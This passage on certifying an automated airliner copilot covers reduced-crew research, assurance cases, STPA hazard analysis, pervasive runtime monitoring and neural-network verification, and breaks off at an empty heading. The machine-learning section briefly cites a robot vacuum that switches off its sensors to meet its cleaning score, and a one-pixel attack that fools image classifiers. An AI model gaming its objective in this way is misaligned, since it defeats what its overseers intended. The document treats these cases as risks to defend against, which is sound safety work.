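European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in all turbojets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned research that included experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

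*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate safety equivalent to that of a normal crew. Available equipment was slower and less accurate than a colleague at noticing that a pilot was incapacitated, and the researchers found no substitute for cross-checking. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Toilet breaks were also a problem, since the lone pilot would have to stay seated for a planned 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go on average a little more than every two hours.

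ARIAS's stakeholder requirements state that the system shall check the "liveliness" of the human crew, and the European researchers found nothing that does this as well as a second pilot. But manufacturers had not given them details of planned systems, so the case for smaller crews remains unproven, and better equipment could change that.

EASA has shifted its rulemaking to "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews. The technology would have to prove its benefit there before the agency considered smaller crews. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had originally planned to decide on reduced-crew operations in 2027. ALPA, the North American pilots' union, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

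Flying the whole way with one pilot is further off. Rutten and colleagues point out in the companion study that if the only pilot collapses, the aircraft must choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. It would need to be able to fly almost fully autonomously, so the pilot's remaining value would be in making decisions when something unforeseen happens.

American airline rules also require at least two pilots, and the FAA has recently become stricter about some smaller jets. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), due for publication on 28 September, ended a practice dating from 1984 of letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally need two. The agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' conditions. Daleo's *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (2026)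 reports that a month later the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring alternatives. One possibility is a supplemental type certificate, which is FAA approval to modify an existing aircraft design.

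## Hazard analysis and the safety argument for the automated copilot

The first of ARIAS's four tasks was to write the copilot's requirements, and the second was to work out how a manufacturer could show that the copilot was safe. Alves and colleagues concluded that the usual evidence would leave large gaps, mainly because much of it rests on the assumption that a pilot will take over when the automation fails.

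### Handing over to a pilot who may not be free

Safety engineers usually treat an autopilot's disconnection as a safe outcome, so they mostly don't assess what happens next. But a lone pilot may be too busy to take over, and may know little about what the automation has been doing, such as managing fuel or planning a route around a storm. A NASA workshop on assuring these systems listed this handover among its open questions.

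The requirement that the machine "never give up" also applies for the whole flight. Engineers often calculate the chance of a critical failure over only the few minutes when it would be dangerous, such as the landing. If a system fails once per million hours, the chance of a failure is one in 20 million during a three-minute landing but about one in 170,000 over a six-hour flight.

Certification guidelines let some electronic engine controllers operate for a limited time with known faults, because their long service record shows how reliable they are. But each controller affects only one engine. A machine with authority over the whole cockpit would have no such record and could do much more damage.

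The team found other gaps in the traditional approach. A company could develop a neural network's software library under DO-178C, and its processor under the equivalent hardware standard, and still know little about what the network had learned. Safety assessments assume that pilots will read about changes to rules and procedures, and don't allow for a machine that needs its own updates. Existing guidance on cockpit interaction mostly covers simple commands, displays and mode settings, so it offers little help with a machine that may dispute an order.

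### Claims, argument and evidence

The team's alternative was an assurance case, which Honeywell's earlier study had also recommended under the name "safety case". An assurance case starts with a claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The manufacturer therefore has to write out the kind of argument that DO-178C leaves implicit.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its software is correct because it passed its tests. The test results are not enough by themselves. The manufacturer also needs evidence that it chose the tests well and that the software on the aircraft is the version it tested. Alves and colleagues would arrange this as follows:

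- Claim: the software on the aircraft is correct.
- First subclaim: engineers have tested the software adequately. Evidence: the results, and a description of how they chose the tests and what the tests covered.
- Second subclaim: the tested software is the software on the aircraft. Evidence: the version records.

Each step in this arrangement rests on either subclaims or evidence, never both, because the team judges the two kinds of step differently. Evidence must be strong enough to cross some threshold. Subclaims must logically entail the claim, so that it cannot be false if they are all true. In most other approaches, the subclaims need only strongly suggest the claim.

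The small example fails by that standard, because well-chosen tests are strong evidence that software is correct but don't prove it. The manufacturer would have to weaken the claim or add a subclaim, perhaps that a mathematical proof covers everything the tests left out.

The team also wanted the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that they had searched for problems so thoroughly that no new information would change their minds. Consider the claim that an aircraft will never land with its wheels up because it will always go around if the gear is not locked. The logic is fine, but an aircraft without enough fuel can't go around, and United Flight 173 shows that this objection is realistic. The argument needs another subclaim about fuel, or an exception for emergencies.

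Sometimes nobody can support the strong claim, as on Air France Flight 447. In such emergencies, Alves and colleagues would accept weaker evidence but still require a complete search for problems. The automated copilot could estimate airspeed from satellite positioning and recent readings before falling back on constant pitch and thrust. If unknown dangers remain, the safety argument should include a subclaim that covers them, even though no evidence can support it, so that reviewers can see the gap.

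The team called its approach property-based because the claims concern properties that the system must have, while a standard like DO-178C mostly lists work that developers must do. Designers can choose a property they can guarantee. For instance, they might be able to prove that the aircraft will never follow a route through closed airspace, even if they cannot predict which route a planner will select.

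### From an argument to a failure rate

Under American guidance, a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby puts that life at about a billion flight hours, of which a manufacturer can test about 100,000. If the only evidence is that the software ran for those 100,000 hours without failure, it has only about a 50% chance of running another 100,000 without failure.

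An assurance case helps by supplying a reason to think that the software has no faults at all. Let p be the probability that it has none, and q the probability that faulty software fails in any given hour. If failures in different hours are independent, the probability of n hours without a failure is

S(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the hours accumulate, while p stays constant. If p = 0.9 and q is one in a million, the second term is almost zero after a billion hours, so S is about 0.9.

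That still isn't good enough, because one in ten aircraft types would be expected to have faulty software. Experience in service can provide some of the remaining confidence. Rushby reports that, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for p above 0.9 the second term stays well above zero if the software has already flown more than a tenth of the hours in question without failing. For a billion hours, that means 100 million hours without failure. A manufacturer doesn't need that many on the first day, because a new type has only a few aircraft. Flight tests could justify the first six months of service, and those six months could help justify the next six.

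This is a sensible way to combine argument with experience, but it works only while the software and its use stay much the same. A major update would make the earlier hours of experience less relevant, and a machine that kept learning would change all the time.

### The landing gear example

The team tried Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out what can go wrong. Traditional hazard analysis concentrates on parts that break. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* adds accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". For example, if the pilot and the machine have just swapped roles and each assumes that the other has lowered the landing gear, the aircraft could land on its belly even though nothing is broken.

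The team used lowering the landing gear as its test case. In a normal crew, the monitoring pilot usually does this after checking the state of the aircraft, the clearance to land and the flying pilot's instructions. The team asked what could go wrong if a machine could also give the command.

The first step was to list accidents and the hazards that lead to them. One hazard was failing to have the landing gear down before touchdown. If the pilots don't know, the aircraft may crash or catch fire, which the team rated catastrophic. If they notice in time, they can go around, and the loss is mostly time and money. The team included such lesser losses because designers would have to consider them later.

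In the second step, the team diagrammed the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and receives feedback. The diagram has two levels. The lower level connects the pilot and the machine with the sensors, the actuators, the aircraft and its surroundings. The upper level connects them with training and with organisations such as the airline. The pilot and the machine have separate lines even where they give the same command, because the pilot presses a button and the machine sends a message over a network. Information about new procedures also reaches them in different ways, so they may have different information.

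The third step was to look for unsafe control actions. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The first entry below comes from the team's example, and the other three illustrate the method.

| How the command is unsafe | The command to lower the gear |
|---|---|
| Missing when safety requires it | The machine doesn't command the gear down before touchdown |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The machine lowers the gear while the aircraft is flying too fast for it |
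| Too early, too late or out of order | The machine lowers the gear so late that it is still moving at touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The machine cancels the command before the gear has locked |

Last, the team asked why a machine might do any of these things. For the first entry, they found a chain of causes. The developers have trained the machine to lower the gear only under certain conditions, such as a particular aircraft mode and set of sensor readings. A sensor fails, so the machine never detects those conditions and, as trained, leaves the gear up. Nobody had properly tested the sensor's reliability or trained the machine to handle its failure.

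The published example ends with the causes and does not turn them into requirements, but some follow fairly directly:

- Developers must include failed and conflicting sensors in the machine's training.
- Engineers must establish how reliable each sensor is before the machine depends on it.
- If the gear is not down by a set height, the machine must warn the pilot, even if its usual conditions for lowering the gear don't hold.

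Elsewhere, the team gives an example that is closer to a finished requirement. If the machine is flying and asks the pilot to lower the gear, it should expect the three green lights that show the gear is locked. If they don't appear within a reasonable time, the machine could repeat the request, look for a fault, lower the gear itself, go around or swap roles with the pilot.

An engineer would have to replace "reasonable" with a number. Suppose the gear takes 15 seconds to lock and the aircraft must go around if it isn't locked by 500 feet. At 140 knots on a 3-degree approach, the aircraft descends about 12 feet per second, so the gear must start moving by about 690 feet. If the machine waits 10 seconds before repeating its request, it must make the first request by about 810 feet, assuming the pilot responds to the second immediately.

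### What the team thought of STPA

STPA was useful before the automated copilot had a detailed design, because the team could start with rough ideas about what it would do and add detail later. The team could also show people, software and organisations in the same diagram, which suited a system that shares its work with a pilot. The usual tables of unsafe actions became hard to follow, so the team drew trees instead. These made it easier to see which actions led to the same hazard.

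STPA's main weakness was that it depends so much on the analyst. It sets out the steps but gives little help with carrying them out, and nobody has experience of flying with this kind of copilot. A real control structure might have hundreds of components, so an analyst working by hand would probably miss something. The team wanted software to do more of the searching and simulations to reveal problems that analysts had not imagined.

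The team also thought STPA needed more information about the system's design. Most STPA examples have one automated controller, but the copilot would have many parts that affect one another. Extra sensors might remove one cause of a missing gear command but create another if their readings conflicted. The team therefore wanted analysts to record the design, the logic behind each command and the assumptions about other parts that each part depends on.

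A harder problem arises when the pilot and the automated copilot, both intelligent controllers, issue conflicting commands. The team thought that if the pilot operates the gear by hand because a sensor seems faulty, the copilot should ask the pilot about it instead of sending the opposite command. But the team also thought the copilot should be able to override a pilot who was incapacitated or trying to crash the aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with its principle that humans can override automation in an emergency. STPA can show that the conflict is dangerous, but designers still have to decide which controller has final authority.

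### STPA and fault trees

Fault tree analysis is the traditional method closest to this one. An analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as landing with the gear up, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. With suitable data, the tree also gives the event's probability. If a landing gear has a normal and an emergency release that fail independently, each once in 10,000 landings, both will fail once in 100 million landings. It is much harder to assign a probability to a pilot and a machine misunderstanding each other.

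In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a 2016 report for the FAA, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to a flight guidance system and compared the results with a fault tree analysis. STPA found three times as many safety issues with the requirements and led to more specific recommendations. The additional findings matter because mistakes in requirements are more likely to affect safety than mistakes in design or code. The report also cites a 2013 talk in which Rushby attributed every reported software incident on a commercial aircraft to parts that met their own requirements but did not work together properly.

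The comparison is encouraging, but it covered one system, and Leveson developed STPA. Results also depend on the analysts' skill with each method. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a practitioner describes drawing a more complete fault tree than Leveson's for a pressure vessel. The practitioner adds that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson took an example from Leveson's book and used another technique to find problems that STPA had missed. Heimdahl and colleagues recommended a trial on an aircraft project in development.

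A later FAA project provided a better test of STPA. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of results with problems that had appeared in service, which neither group had known about. Using STPA, the specialists found real flaws that the standard assessments had missed, and they recommended adding it to modern safety assessments.

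Most of the specialists also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. That is weaker evidence, because the causes of its two crashes were already well known. Another reason for caution is that Thomas had helped develop STPA. Still, the comparison with unknown service problems is hard to dismiss and is more informative than counting issues.

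Thomas and Van Houdt report that the certification process can discourage manufacturers from using stronger methods. A manufacturer that tries one may find new concerns, and telling the regulator about them could delay certification. Without clear rules for such methods, companies have little reason to share what they find.

### Putting a pilot's beliefs into logic

Analysts using STPA often trace an unsafe action to a false belief, such as thinking the landing gear is down. In an appendix, Alves and colleagues examined whether formal logic could make such analysis more exact. They took a logic devised by Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe and encoded it in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

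In this logic, K(P) means that the pilot knows P, and B(P) means that the pilot believes it. If → means "implies", three of its rules are:

K(P) → P

B(P) → not B(not P)

Q → B(K(P))

The first rule is that whatever the pilot knows is true. The second is that the pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite. The third, which follows from more basic rules, is that a pilot who takes an action Q must believe that he knows P, the information that makes Q safe.

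Ahrenbach and Goodloe used the logic to explain the crash of Air India Flight 855. Let P be "all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank". Only the captain's indicator showed a right bank, so P was false and he couldn't have known P. Because he banked steeply left, he must have believed that he knew P. If he had known that he didn't know P, he would also have believed that he didn't know it, which contradicts his belief that he did. So he didn't know that he didn't know P.

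Ahrenbach and Goodloe call the missing ability negative introspection. They explain three other accidents the same way and recommend improving this ability to prevent similar accidents.

PVS confirmed that the conclusion followed from the rules, but encoding the rules showed that the proof had little to do with flying. Nothing in the rules connects P with Q. Alves and colleagues point out that P could be "today is Christmas Day". On any other date, the same proof would lead to the conclusion that the captain's ignorance about Christmas caused the crash.

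The rules also contradict each other, at least in the PVS version. The third rule holds for any P and any true Q, so P can be "the gear is down" or "the gear is not down". The pilot then believes that he knows each of them and, by the first rule, believes both, which the second rule forbids. A contradictory set of rules can be used to prove anything. Ahrenbach and Goodloe meant P to be the condition that makes Q safe, so writing that connection into the rules might solve the problem.

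Their explanation doesn't fit all the accidents either. The pilots of Birgenair Flight 301 and Aeroperú Flight 603 knew that their instruments were faulty but couldn't fly safely without reliable readings. Alves and colleagues thought the Air India captain simply had a false belief, which the same logic can express. They would prefer automation that compares the instruments and challenges the pilot's mistake.

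The team then tried a simpler approach based on Flight 447. They modelled the aircraft and the pilot's beliefs as separate sets of variables, and used a model checker to search for a sequence of events leading to a stall. The checker found one with four steps. First, the airspeed tubes become blocked, which turns off the autopilot and the stall protection. Second, the instruments disagree, and the pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes the stall protection is on. Third, the pilot pulls back on the stick, and fourth, the aircraft stalls.

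This model is much easier to check against the real event. However, it already contained a rule that made the pilot pull back in exactly those circumstances, so the result shows that the technique works but reveals nothing new about the accident. Alves and colleagues considered both approaches too preliminary to recommend or reject.

### Would two reviewers agree?

DO-178C sets the same 71 objectives for every Level A applicant to meet and every reviewer to check. With an assurance case, each manufacturer writes its own argument, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is convincing. A skilled writer might also make a weak design look safe. Alves and colleagues admit that assurance cases "cannot yet guarantee effectiveness", because nobody fully understands which parts of current practice make aircraft safe.

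Their rule for judging each step is a partial answer, because it lets two reviewers who disagree find out whether they are disputing the logic or the strength of a piece of evidence. The team also wanted someone to argue against each case, since the people who wrote it will tend to notice whatever supports it. Future editions of DO-178C could provide templates, so that applicants with similar systems would use similar arguments. Fixed objectives also need judgement, as Jacklin had pointed out about DO-178B.

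The team did not set an evidence threshold, which is still a problem. Suppose a case depends on 20 independent claims. If reviewers accept 99% confidence in each, their confidence that all 20 are true is only 82%. To reach 90%, they would need about 99.5% for each claim. Two authorities could easily choose different thresholds, and few people can reliably tell 99% confidence from 99.5%. Templates would help most with familiar systems, where the existing objectives also work best.

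### The Overarching Properties

In 2018, Alves and colleagues expected the FAA's work on "overarching properties" to give manufacturers more freedom to use assurance cases. The approach would replace a long list of objectives with three properties that any acceptable product must have. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't cover, including machine learning.

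The most detailed recent example is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), from the engine and avionics maker GE. It applies the properties to a hypothetical Level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The FAA published the report in July, with a notice that it is not FAA policy.

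| Property | What must be true | What it means for the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want | The requirements and training images suit the conditions in which the aircraft will land |
| Correctness | The product does what the written behaviour says, in foreseeable conditions | Separate test images show that the network meets its requirements |
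| Innocuity | Anything the written behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect | Other requirements deal with every way the network could cause harm |

The system has three cameras, each with its own neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line from a camera image. A filter is supposed to reject images unlike those in the training data. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

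For its example, GE used a small network that other researchers had trained on about 179,000 flight simulator images of morning, afternoon, night and cloudy conditions. On new images, the network's error score was four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. A safety argument has to deal with that weakness, because a network can produce a wrong answer even when nothing in it has failed. Paul and colleagues therefore count any network behaviour that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition, even if it is normal for the network.

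Innocuity was the hardest property to show. Reviewers of conventional software can look for code that no requirement explains, but they cannot do this with the weights of a neural network. Under GE's argument, engineers must instead identify every failure condition and write a requirement that deals with it, either in the network's own software or in equipment that uses its output. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that proving the list of failure conditions complete is hard, so the argument depends heavily on the hazard analysis.

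The objection about consistency also applies to GE's approach, which sets out what an applicant must show but not how to show it. Two manufacturers could support the same statement about training data with very different tests. Paul and colleagues expect each applicant to agree on a detailed plan suited to the assurance level, much as applicants do under DO-178C. They leave open how to test whether the images represent real conditions well enough, and how to estimate a network's probability of failure.

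Under the sample requirements, the network must compute the aircraft's angle to the centre line, but no requirement specifies how accurate the answer must be. The flight management system must also announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the three networks are identical, they may all make the same mistake at night without triggering the alarm. Even when the estimates do disagree, the delay before the alarm depends on the length of a cycle. At one image per second, the rate in the simulator data, ten cycles would take ten seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 100 knots covers about 500 metres.

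GE's hazard analysis rates both incorrect steering and a complete loss of steering as catastrophic. GE considered versions with and without a human who could take over. Without one, even a prompt alarm could just replace incorrect steering with a complete loss of steering. The requirements are only examples, but a real system would need some way to keep steering after the alarm.

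## Architecture, monitoring and verification of learned components in the automated copilot

The hazard analysis left open whether the pilot or the automated copilot should prevail when their commands conflict. Alves and colleagues answered this question more strictly in the architectural part of their study than in their own requirements. They held that there can be only one ultimate authority in any situation. Designers must choose it in advance, because whoever decides what kind of situation it is already has the authority. If the copilot can overrule a malicious pilot, it can also overrule a pilot who is trying to correct the copilot's mistake. The team concluded that no single design can handle both a malicious pilot and a mistaken copilot.

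Illness is a little easier to handle than malice. Suppose the pilot has a seizure and kicks the rudder hard over. The team wants the copilot to detect the unusual input, infer that the pilot is incapacitated, take the controls and keep announcing that it has done so. A lockout would help by requiring the pilot to perform several separate actions to override the copilot. A pilot having a seizure is unlikely to complete them, but any healthy pilot could, including a malicious one, so the human still has ultimate authority.

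Confusion about authority can also cause trouble on an ordinary flight. In one of the team's examples, air traffic control requests an altitude change while the pilot is out of the cockpit. The pilot comes back, finds the aircraft climbing and demands control. The automated copilot is supposed to explain the new instruction and agree on the next step with the pilot before handing over control.

### Connecting the copilot to the aircraft

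The least invasive design is a robot that sits in the copilot's seat and uses the same levers and displays as a person. Aurora Flight Sciences built one for ALIAS, a DARPA cockpit automation programme. In a video of the prototype, Alves and colleagues noticed that part of the robot's arm pushed the yoke (the pilot's control wheel) forward and turned it clockwise for four seconds, as a side effect of an intended movement. Bumping the yoke can disconnect the autopilot, and they report that such accidents have led to the loss of at least two airliners.

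The prototype arm was also too slow to be useful, but one that moved fast enough would have the energy to smash a window or pin the pilot. A shorter arm would be safer, though it might not reach all the controls.

Another design taps the aircraft's existing data cables, so nobody has to open the equipment at either end. The copilot can block a message and substitute its own, or let the message through and then countermand it. Each tap adds a small delay, so engineers have to recheck the timing of every urgent signal that passes through one.

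Two further designs connect the copilot to points inside the other equipment. In the "porcupine", a central box has a separate wire to every point where the copilot may need to override a signal. It gets its name because the box might not have enough surface area for all the connections. The remote-agents design replaces the wires with a new network that links the central box to small agents built into each piece of equipment. The wiring, which the team treats as the only difference between the two designs, affects how the system fails. If one wire breaks in the porcupine, the copilot loses one signal, whereas a fault in the shared network could cut it off from all of them, so that network has to be extremely dependable.

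Existing networks would have trouble carrying the extra traffic. The median avionics message is 8 bytes, and at that size an Ethernet-based aircraft network uses about 90% of its capacity for overhead. The team estimated that it would take 24 Ethernet switches to match the capacity and dependability of one backplane of SAFEbus, a network designed for avionics.

The copilot also needs sensors to replace a pilot's senses. Pilots notice smoke, engine noise and vibration as well as what they see outside, so the team's list of possible sensors includes microphones and gas detectors as well as cameras and radar. The sensors must be accurate enough for the copilot to follow the rules for visual flight. In one class of American airspace, the pilot must be able to see for 3 miles and stay at least 500 feet below any cloud, 1,000 feet above it or 2,000 feet to the side. Pilots judge these distances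 by eye. If a machine's estimate is off by a few hundred feet, it may apply the wrong set of flight rules.

Designers can let each camera process its own images and send on only a short description, such as "bird ahead", which makes faults easier to isolate. If the cameras instead send raw images to a central computer, it can combine data from all the sensors, but this requires more power and wiring. Either way, a copilot that serves as a backup for the pilot needs its own sensors and its own path to the controls, because one blocked airspeed tube could otherwise give both of them wrong readings.

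### One learned pilot or many small parts

Haitham Baomar and Peter Bentley built an autopilot that learns by observing a human pilot in a simulator. It has as many as 14 small neural networks, each with a narrow task, such as turning roll data into aileron commands. A simple flow chart determines several times a second which networks are in control. Baomar and Bentley reported that the autopilot could handle severe weather and emergencies.

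Small networks are easier to verify than one large one, but Alves and colleagues suspected that the copilot's networks were small only because they left so much out. The network for fires had learned from a single scenario, and there was no sign that the elevator network accounted for flap settings or a partial hydraulic failure.

The team would keep the system divided into parts and give each part written requirements, including its assumptions about the others. The radios should not depend on the autopilot. The flight management system may depend on the autopilot, but the autopilot should not depend on it. Engineers could then verify each part separately and combine the results.

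An integrator above the copilot's parts would give them all the same assessment of the situation. To show why this matters, the team cites speculation about Emirates Flight 521, which crashed during an aborted landing in 2016. The landing gear may have retracted because one system treated the aircraft as airborne, while go-around thrust may have stayed off because another treated it as on the ground.

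### Monitoring the whole aircraft

A conventional monitor checks a single function's inputs, outputs and sometimes internal state against properties derived from that function's requirements. This is hard to do for a learned component, which often has training examples instead of requirements.

The team's main proposal was pervasive monitoring, a form of runtime assurance that compares the state of the whole aircraft and its surroundings with a model of safe flight. The model would come from sources such as the FAA's handbooks. The monitor covers the human pilot's actions as well as the copilot's, and does not examine how either reached a decision. For instance, a copilot may need complicated logic to decide when to raise the landing gear, but the monitor's rule might only be that the gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in an emergency.

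In the robot arm example, a conventional monitor that checked only whether the robot had moved the right switch would find nothing wrong. If the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft began to descend, a pervasive monitor would detect the descent whatever the cause, but only after the aircraft had started to break a rule. A conventional monitor can catch a failing component earlier if someone has written the right requirement for it.

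Pervasive monitoring also misses dangers that no rule describes or no sensor detects. Rushby argued in a talk that it would "surely have prevented" several fatal crashes of partly automated cars, including one in which a Tesla did not detect a truck crossing its path. That seems too confident because, although the monitor has the easier task of finding obstacles but not the lane, he also suggested that it might use the car's own sensors, which could miss the truck again.

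As with the monitor for an adaptive controller, the case for trusting this one starts with its simplicity. Engineers can also estimate the risk that it will miss a dangerous condition by multiplying the probability that the aircraft gets into one by the probability that the monitor is faulty, provided they take some care in estimating both. They can't usually multiply the failure rates of two systems, because the same difficult situation may defeat both. They can here because a monitor with no faults catches every violation it was designed to catch.

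Alves and colleagues put the total risk per flight hour at no more than

c1 × F × M1 + c2 × M2

F is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and copilot, gets into a potentially catastrophic condition, and M1 is the probability that the monitor misses it. M2 is the probability of a false alarm. c1 is the cost of a missed danger, and c2 is the cost of a false alarm.

For a catastrophic failure, F × M1 has to be about one in a billion. The team suggested an M1 of 0.1 but acknowledged that this number was arbitrary. It would require about 90% confidence that the monitor is perfect, and would allow F to be one in 100 million. The team also allowed roughly one false alarm per aircraft per year, and converted this to an M2 of one in 10,000 hours.

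At these rates, the monitor would give about one warning of a catastrophic condition and 10,000 false alarms over 100 million flight hours. Warnings of real but less serious problems would improve the ratio, but the team recognised that pilots might still learn to dismiss the alarm. A more sensitive monitor would miss fewer dangers but give more false alarms.

The team is also inconsistent about how hard monitoring would be. It describes checking a flight against the rules as straightforward, but later calls it "a daunting challenge" to design a monitor that can handle every critical situation and is still simple enough to verify. The hard parts are writing a complete set of rules and knowing which ones apply at each moment. In the later passage, the monitor also takes over with restricted commands when it finds unacceptable behaviour, which would make it even more complicated. The team's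 advice to start with a small monitor and a few achievable rules seems sensible.

### Testing the pilot and the copilot as a crew

A monitor can check that at every moment either the pilot or the copilot has accepted responsibility for flying, but Alves and colleagues thought that only simulation, experiment and experience could establish whether the two work well together.

The proposed evaluation of the copilot begins with examinations similar to those airlines give pilots. One example is a knowledge check on the flight management system, which a pilot might take after training, after a software update or as part of a periodic review.

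| Subject | What the human pilot does | What the automated copilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Current software and navigation data | Finds the right pages and confirms the versions | Runs a check at start-up and installs any update |
| Operating modes | Explains how three modes differ | Checks that the selected mode matches the display |
| Sensors | Looks up their status and compares it with other displays | Monitors them continuously and alerts the crew to problems |
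| Heading and position | Switches between magnetic and true heading and confirms that the displays change | Checks both headings, and compares satellite position with other navigation data |

Some of the paired pilot and copilot tests measure different things. A pilot who can explain the difference between two modes probably understands when to use each, but an automated copilot that confirms a mode matches its display has shown only that one piece of software works. More demanding simulator tests would have to cover judgement. The team wanted graded scores for these, such as how quickly and accurately the copilot performed a manoeuvre, but left the pass marks as "X".

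The next step is to test the copilot with people in the simulator. These tests would vary the weather, the pilot's health and experience, and how much the pilot trusts the copilot. They would also include pilots who distract the copilot or make unwanted inputs.

Past incidents can provide scenarios for testing the automated copilot. The team cites a review of American safety reports in which crews had mismanaged their tasks in 79 of 324 accidents and 231 of 470 incidents. In one such incident, a Boeing 737 captain was practising an unfamiliar satellite-guided approach to Jacksonville when he accidentally put the autopilot into the wrong mode. The first officer told him several times to stop descending, but he didn't respond. The aircraft descended to about 1,700 feet, 900 feet below the charted altitude, and air traffic control had to alert the crew. A simulation could recreate that approach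 to test whether captains respond better to the automated copilot's warnings than this captain did to the first officer's.

Another study the team cites divides such breakdowns into differences over actions, over information, and over how to evaluate the same information. Crews found differences in evaluation by far the hardest to resolve. These may be even harder to resolve between a person and a machine, because the two process information differently.

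Such tests don't fit the usual verification process well. Engineers normally run a test until something fails, but a pilot can make a mistake and then recover. Engineers also break requirements down until each applies to a single component, but no component is responsible for a crew's shared awareness of the situation.

### Three kinds of learning

The team's 2018 survey of machine learning is still useful for its account of what engineers can and can't establish about each kind of learning, although neural network verification has advanced since then.

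Unsupervised learning is hard to verify because there is usually no right answer to compare its output with, but it can help monitor other software. Engineers can use it to define an envelope around the training data and check during flight whether the current input falls inside it.

Suppose a component is trained on data from level flight, with the nose 1 to 4 degrees up and almost no climb, and from climbs, with the nose 8 to 12 degrees up and a gain of 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute. A single envelope around all the data would include an aircraft that has its nose 11 degrees up but isn't climbing, and so may be close to a stall. Separate envelopes for level flight and climbs would exclude it. The method the team describes guarantees that the envelopes contain all the training data, but not that they fit tightly or that the data cover everything the aircraft will meet.

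In supervised learning, engineers test the trained software on examples held back from training, which shows how it performs on similar data. This test is less informative about rare events, because a training set drawn from a million flight hours has only about a 0.1% chance of containing an event that occurs once in a billion hours. Learned classifiers can also be fragile. In one experiment that Alves and colleagues cite, changing a single pixel made neural networks misclassify 73.8% of the images attacked. Checking that inputs fall within the envelope of the training data might not catch such errors, because an image with one altered pixel is still very close to that data.

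The team suggested two partial defences. Several networks trained on different data could vote, which helps if they don't share a weakness. Software could also ignore a sudden change in the network's answer until it persists, so that one "taxiway" in a long run of "runway" has no effect. The second defence assumes the scene changes slowly, and it would delay the response to a real obstacle that appeared suddenly.

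Reinforcement learning adds the risk of training a system to maximize a badly chosen score. In the survey's example, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean until it detects no more dirt switches off its sensors. However, engineers can often block unsafe actions before they happen, and much of the research on safe reinforcement learning aims at this.

| Technique | What it establishes | What it assumes |
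|---|---|---|
| Human teacher | A person stops dangerous actions during training | The person notices every danger, over thousands of trials |
| Shield | The software never takes an action that breaks the stated safety rules | The rules are complete and the model of the surroundings is accurate |
| Verified abstract policies | The strategies the software may explore meet stated limits, such as a maximum probability of failure | The probabilities in the model are right |
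| Proof combined with a runtime check of the model | The software is safe while events match the model | The check notices when they stop matching |
| Risk measures | The software explores more cautiously, with no firm guarantee | The measure reflects the real danger |

A shield designed to keep an aircraft above 1,000 feet can fail even if its proof is correct, because the proof relies on the designers' model, which may be incomplete. For example, if the software can choose to descend by 200 or 400 feet from 1,300 feet, the shield blocks the 400-foot descent. But if the model omits downdraughts and one pushes the aircraft down another 150 feet, the permitted descent ends at 950 feet.

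### How to prove something about a neural network

A proof about a network covers every input in a chosen range. The following tiny network has one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose y is a steering command that must never exceed 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation calculates a range for each neuron separately. Since h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at least 0, y is at most 1. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the requirement.

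A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h1 is never above (x + 1)/2 and h2 is never below (x − 0.5)/4. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75

The x terms cancel because this method keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same input. The bound is still too high, so the verifier splits the problem in two. When x is negative, both neurons give zero and y = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, h1 is exactly x and h2 is never below (x − 0.5)/2, which gives

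y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

The requirement therefore holds for every input.

The first two methods never prove a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one. Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with every neuron, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Practical tools do far better than the worst case because good bounds resolve most cases early and graphics processors (GPUs) can work on thousands of the rest at once.

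### What verifiers can prove now

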